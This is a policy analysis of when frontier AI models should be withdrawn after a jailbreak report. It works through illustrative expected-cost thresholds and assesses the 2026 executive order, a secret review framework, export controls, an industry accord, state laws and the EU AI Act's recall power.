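In the earlier example, a jailbreak report raised officials' estimate of the chance of a serious flaw to 12%, and a negative test then lowered it to 1.4%. At 12%, the expected harm from leaving the model up is $120 million a day, six times the cost of withdrawing it, so a pause is justified. At 1.4%, the expected harm is $14 million a day, less than the cost of keeping the model offline, so officials should restore access.

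The decision to pause is much less sensitive to the figures than the decision to return. A day offline would have to cost six times as much before a 12% belief stopped justifying a pause. But if a day's exposure caused $1.5 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 1.3%, and the model would have to stay offline at a belief of 1.4%.

The rule also puts a value on testing. Suppose officials are planning for the next 30 days and start from the 12% belief. Leaving the model up costs around $3.5 billion in expected harm, and keeping it offline throughout costs $600 million. They could instead pause for one day, run the test and follow the result. There is a 19% chance that the test comes out positive and the model stays down for 29 more days, at a cost of $580 million. Otherwise the model returns with a 1.44% chance of a flaw (the 1.4% before rounding), which costs $418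 million over the same 29 days. In millions of dollars, the average cost is

20 + 0.19 × 580 + 0.81 × 418 ≈ 470,

or about $130 million less than keeping the model offline.

The officials' starting belief in that example was 10%, five times the threshold, so the rule would have required holding the model back at launch. A negative result from the same test would have lowered the 10% to about 1.2%, low enough to release the model. With figures like these, officials have little reason to wait for a jailbreak report before running the test.

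### The same evidence, different thresholds

Few people who make these decisions feel all of the costs. A developer loses revenue for every day offline but pays for only part of the damage when a criminal misuses its model. An official gets the blame for an attack but hardly any for the work that users couldn't do. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the harm and the official feels a fifth of the cost of withdrawal (also invented):

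| Who decides | Cost of a day offline, as they feel it | Harm from a day's exposure, as they feel it | Withdraws above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every cost | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| The developer | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| The official | $4 million | $1 billion | 0.4% |

Even if both read the evidence perfectly, the developer would leave the model up at 12% and the official would keep it offline at 1.4%. This kind of difference could explain some of the argument between Amodei and Bessent on June 12, although they also disagreed about the facts.

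Legal liability would lower the developer's threshold for withdrawing the model. If courts made the developer pay for half the harm, the threshold would fall to 4%. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei arguing that following AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes.

### What the rule leaves out

The $20 million covers the developer and its customers, but not the people those customers protect. When a hospital's security team loses the model, patients bear some of the risk. Adding $20 million a day for lost defense would raise the threshold to 4%. The added losses would have to exceed $100 million a day to rule out a pause at 12%. They could be that large if the model was finding serious flaws in widely used software.

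Withdrawal also damages trust, and much of that damage occurs on the first day. A company that has built its product on a model may not come back after even an overnight shutdown. Suppose this lost trust costs $300 million, however long the shutdown lasts. If officials can test the reported technique in a day, leaving the model up during the test costs $120 million in expected harm and withdrawing it costs $320 million, so leaving it up is cheaper. If testing takes a week, the figures are $840 million and $440 million, so withdrawal is cheaper. The two options cost the same if testing takes three days. Governments with testers ready to start at once would therefore need fewer shutdowns.

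The effect on reporting is the hardest cost to estimate. Ben Murphy warned that the June order could make companies less open with the government. Suppose fear of a shutdown leads them to conceal one serious flaw in ten for an extra 20 days. If each concealed flaw does $20 billion of harm, the average across all serious flaws is $2 billion, as much as 100 days offline costs. An order that seems to cost little for the current model could therefore lead to very large losses from the next one.

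The opposite effect is also possible, since a developer that has seen a rival suddenly lose its best product has a reason to test its own safeguards more thoroughly before launch. Nobody has measured either effect, and both depend on whether companies think officials punish them for having weak safeguards or for reporting problems.

### When the developer decides alone

Developers sometimes hold a model back at their own expense. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed the same day would make decisions like this more formal, though its executives would still make them.

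Anthropic announced a delay of its own in late November, in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

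CNN reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, in a story Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur and KTVU describe only a delay in training, and the CNN story also notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months. CNN also reported a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

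A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, only a few months separate the leading American companies. Anthropic had also listed its shares on November 19 and had new investors to satisfy. But outsiders can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway, and nobody outside the company could have required it. The extra time is mostly for work on preventing theft and on alignment, so it is little evidence of how Anthropic would handle the next report of a jailbreak.

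### What the June 2 executive order asks for

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to create the classified cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework for early access. Models above the benchmark's threshold count as "covered frontier models".

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get it early. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release, which sounds like the public launch. If a developer releases a model to partners in March and to the public in June, the government gets access before the March release. When both launches fall on the same day, as they did for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two readings give the same date. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer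 that offered two days would still comply with the text.

An unsigned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

The executive order can't be used to block a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final text ruled this out.

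Two standard clauses near the end of the executive order weaken that promise. One preserves the powers agencies already had, which included export controls. Under the other, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks officials have introduced licensing anyway can't sue to enforce the promise. It would have to find another law that the officials had broken.

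The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so a model with alarming skills in biology but ordinary ones in hacking might never qualify as covered. It doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards hold, which was the subject of the dispute over Fable 5. Officials could use their 30 days to test the safeguards as well, but the text contains no instruction to do so.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

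The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and briefed companies on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A White House official acknowledged that the document was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

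The results can also stay secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the outcome of a review or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but a developer whose review went badly would have no reason to mention it.

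Secrecy also favors the companies that saw the review framework in preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of that preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published. A small developer can hardly decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what the reviewers will ask for.

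The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It says in its complaint that it wants only the framework's text, the terms, the list of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, not the classified benchmark or threshold. The requested details are roughly those that could be public without helping an attacker. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework still appeared unpublished in early December.

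Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of a review, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, and that it lets people suspect favoritism whether officials approve a model or object to it. That seems right about public trust. A secret review could still make models safer if testers find flaws and developers fix them, as happened in the government's work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. But outsiders would be unable to verify the improvement.

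### Whether the Fable 5 order created unofficial licensing

Commerce told Anthropic in a June 12 letter to apply for a license before exporting two models, which did create a licensing requirement in the narrow sense. The dispute is over whether developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model at all, even though no law requires it.

Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says they effectively do, and calls the result a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It cites the shutdown of Fable 5, the unpublished framework and a private agreement in late June under which, it alleges, OpenAI limited its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. In a companion page on the lawsuit, the group says the executive branch is "now choosing which companies can release their products". These are a plaintiff's claims, and at least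 one detail is wrong or badly unclear. The complaint says the directive led to a worldwide suspension within 90 minutes, but users kept access for several hours after the letter arrived.

The government's conduct also supports the charge. An official said future models at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and the deal that restored Fable 5 covered models Anthropic had not yet built.

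However, the executive order explicitly says that it does not create a licensing system, and the controls covered one company's models for less than three weeks. A licensing system normally has an application, criteria and a penalty for going ahead without approval, and no developer is known to have faced all of these before a launch. Protect Democracy's account of the government's actions does not name a release that the framework has stopped.

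*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), published by the law firm Ropes & Gray before the shutdown, took a middle position. It described the executive order as voluntary in form but said it set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. The export controls then gave developers a reason to use that system. Suppose each day of lost sales costs a developer $20 million. A review that delays a launch by two days would cost $40 million, and an 18-day shutdown would cost $360 million. The developer should then volunteer if refusing would raise its chance of a shutdown by more than about 11 percentage points. After June, a cautious company could easily believe that refusing would raise the chance by that much.

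The public record doesn't support calling the framework "licensing", but developers face more pressure than "voluntary" suggests. The lawsuit won't settle whether officials had the power they used, because it seeks only the release of documents. Those documents might still show whether the framework sets any consequence for a developer that declines to take part.

The emergency route has one clear advantage, which is speed. Commerce acted within a day of receiving Amazon's report, and at a 12% belief each extra day with the model online would have cost $100 million more than a day offline. But the letter gave no end date and no test that Anthropic could pass to get the order lifted, so the company had to negotiate.

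### What the accord and the new laws add

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on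 Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet those deadlines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law doesn't let it block a release. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he reads this as one document for the law and another "for real". A company could have good reasons to keep a legal document narrow, but regulators then learn less from it about how the company actually makes decisions.

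Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. An audit can reveal that a developer has broken its own rules, which a published framework alone can't do. But an audit alone doesn't determine whether a model should be on the market, and a company with lax rules could pass.

The European Union comes closest to having a statutory power over release. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must state its grounds and, except in urgent cases, hear the provider first. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The power applies only to the European market, so the Commission could not have used it to order a global shutdown.

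### A power to block, with reasons and an appeal

The oversight that Anthropic requested two days before the order would have been an American version of this power. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that frontier models should have to pass technical tests "like airplanes", and that the government should be able to reverse a release as well as block one. The November essay turned this into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The other two principles would control the overall pace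 of progress and limit how far AI systems can develop their own successors.

The proposal asks for more than the White House accord does, and it would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. Critics such as Sacks might see another attempt at regulatory capture, since a company with a large safety staff can handle mandatory testing more easily than a small rival. But the proposal would also expose Anthropic to the kind of decision it fought in June, and Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further.

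Mowshowitz supports the direction but doubts that a law that only required testing would change much, because the major developers already test their models and use outside testers. He also worries that a company could write the required risk reports without revealing much, and he says the evaluators now inside the companies have not received all the access the companies promised. A statute would therefore have to define what counts as failing a test and what happens when a model fails.

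The argument over Fable 5 would have been very different if officials had been required to justify their decision by writing down which dangerous tasks they believed Amazon's technique made possible. Anthropic could have tested that claim the same evening. An appeal to people outside the Commerce Department would have let someone who had not already taken a side review Anthropic's replication.

If the regulator had to hold a hearing before it could act, a ten-day wait at a 12% belief would cost $1.2 billion in expected harm. A statute could avoid this by allowing a short hold first and requiring the reasons, the tests and the hearing while the model is offline. At $20 million a day, a three-day hold that ended with a negative test would cost $60 million, compared with $360 million for the 18 days that Fable 5 was down. The hold should lapse automatically unless the regulator produces new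 evidence, because an official who bears few of the costs of withdrawal has little reason to end it.

Legal powers also don't guarantee good judgment. Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had ample authority over the 737 MAX but left it in service after the first crash. An AI regulator would start with far less experience than the FAA. If it relied on CAISI as it stood in November, its testing center would also be short of money and have no permanent head.
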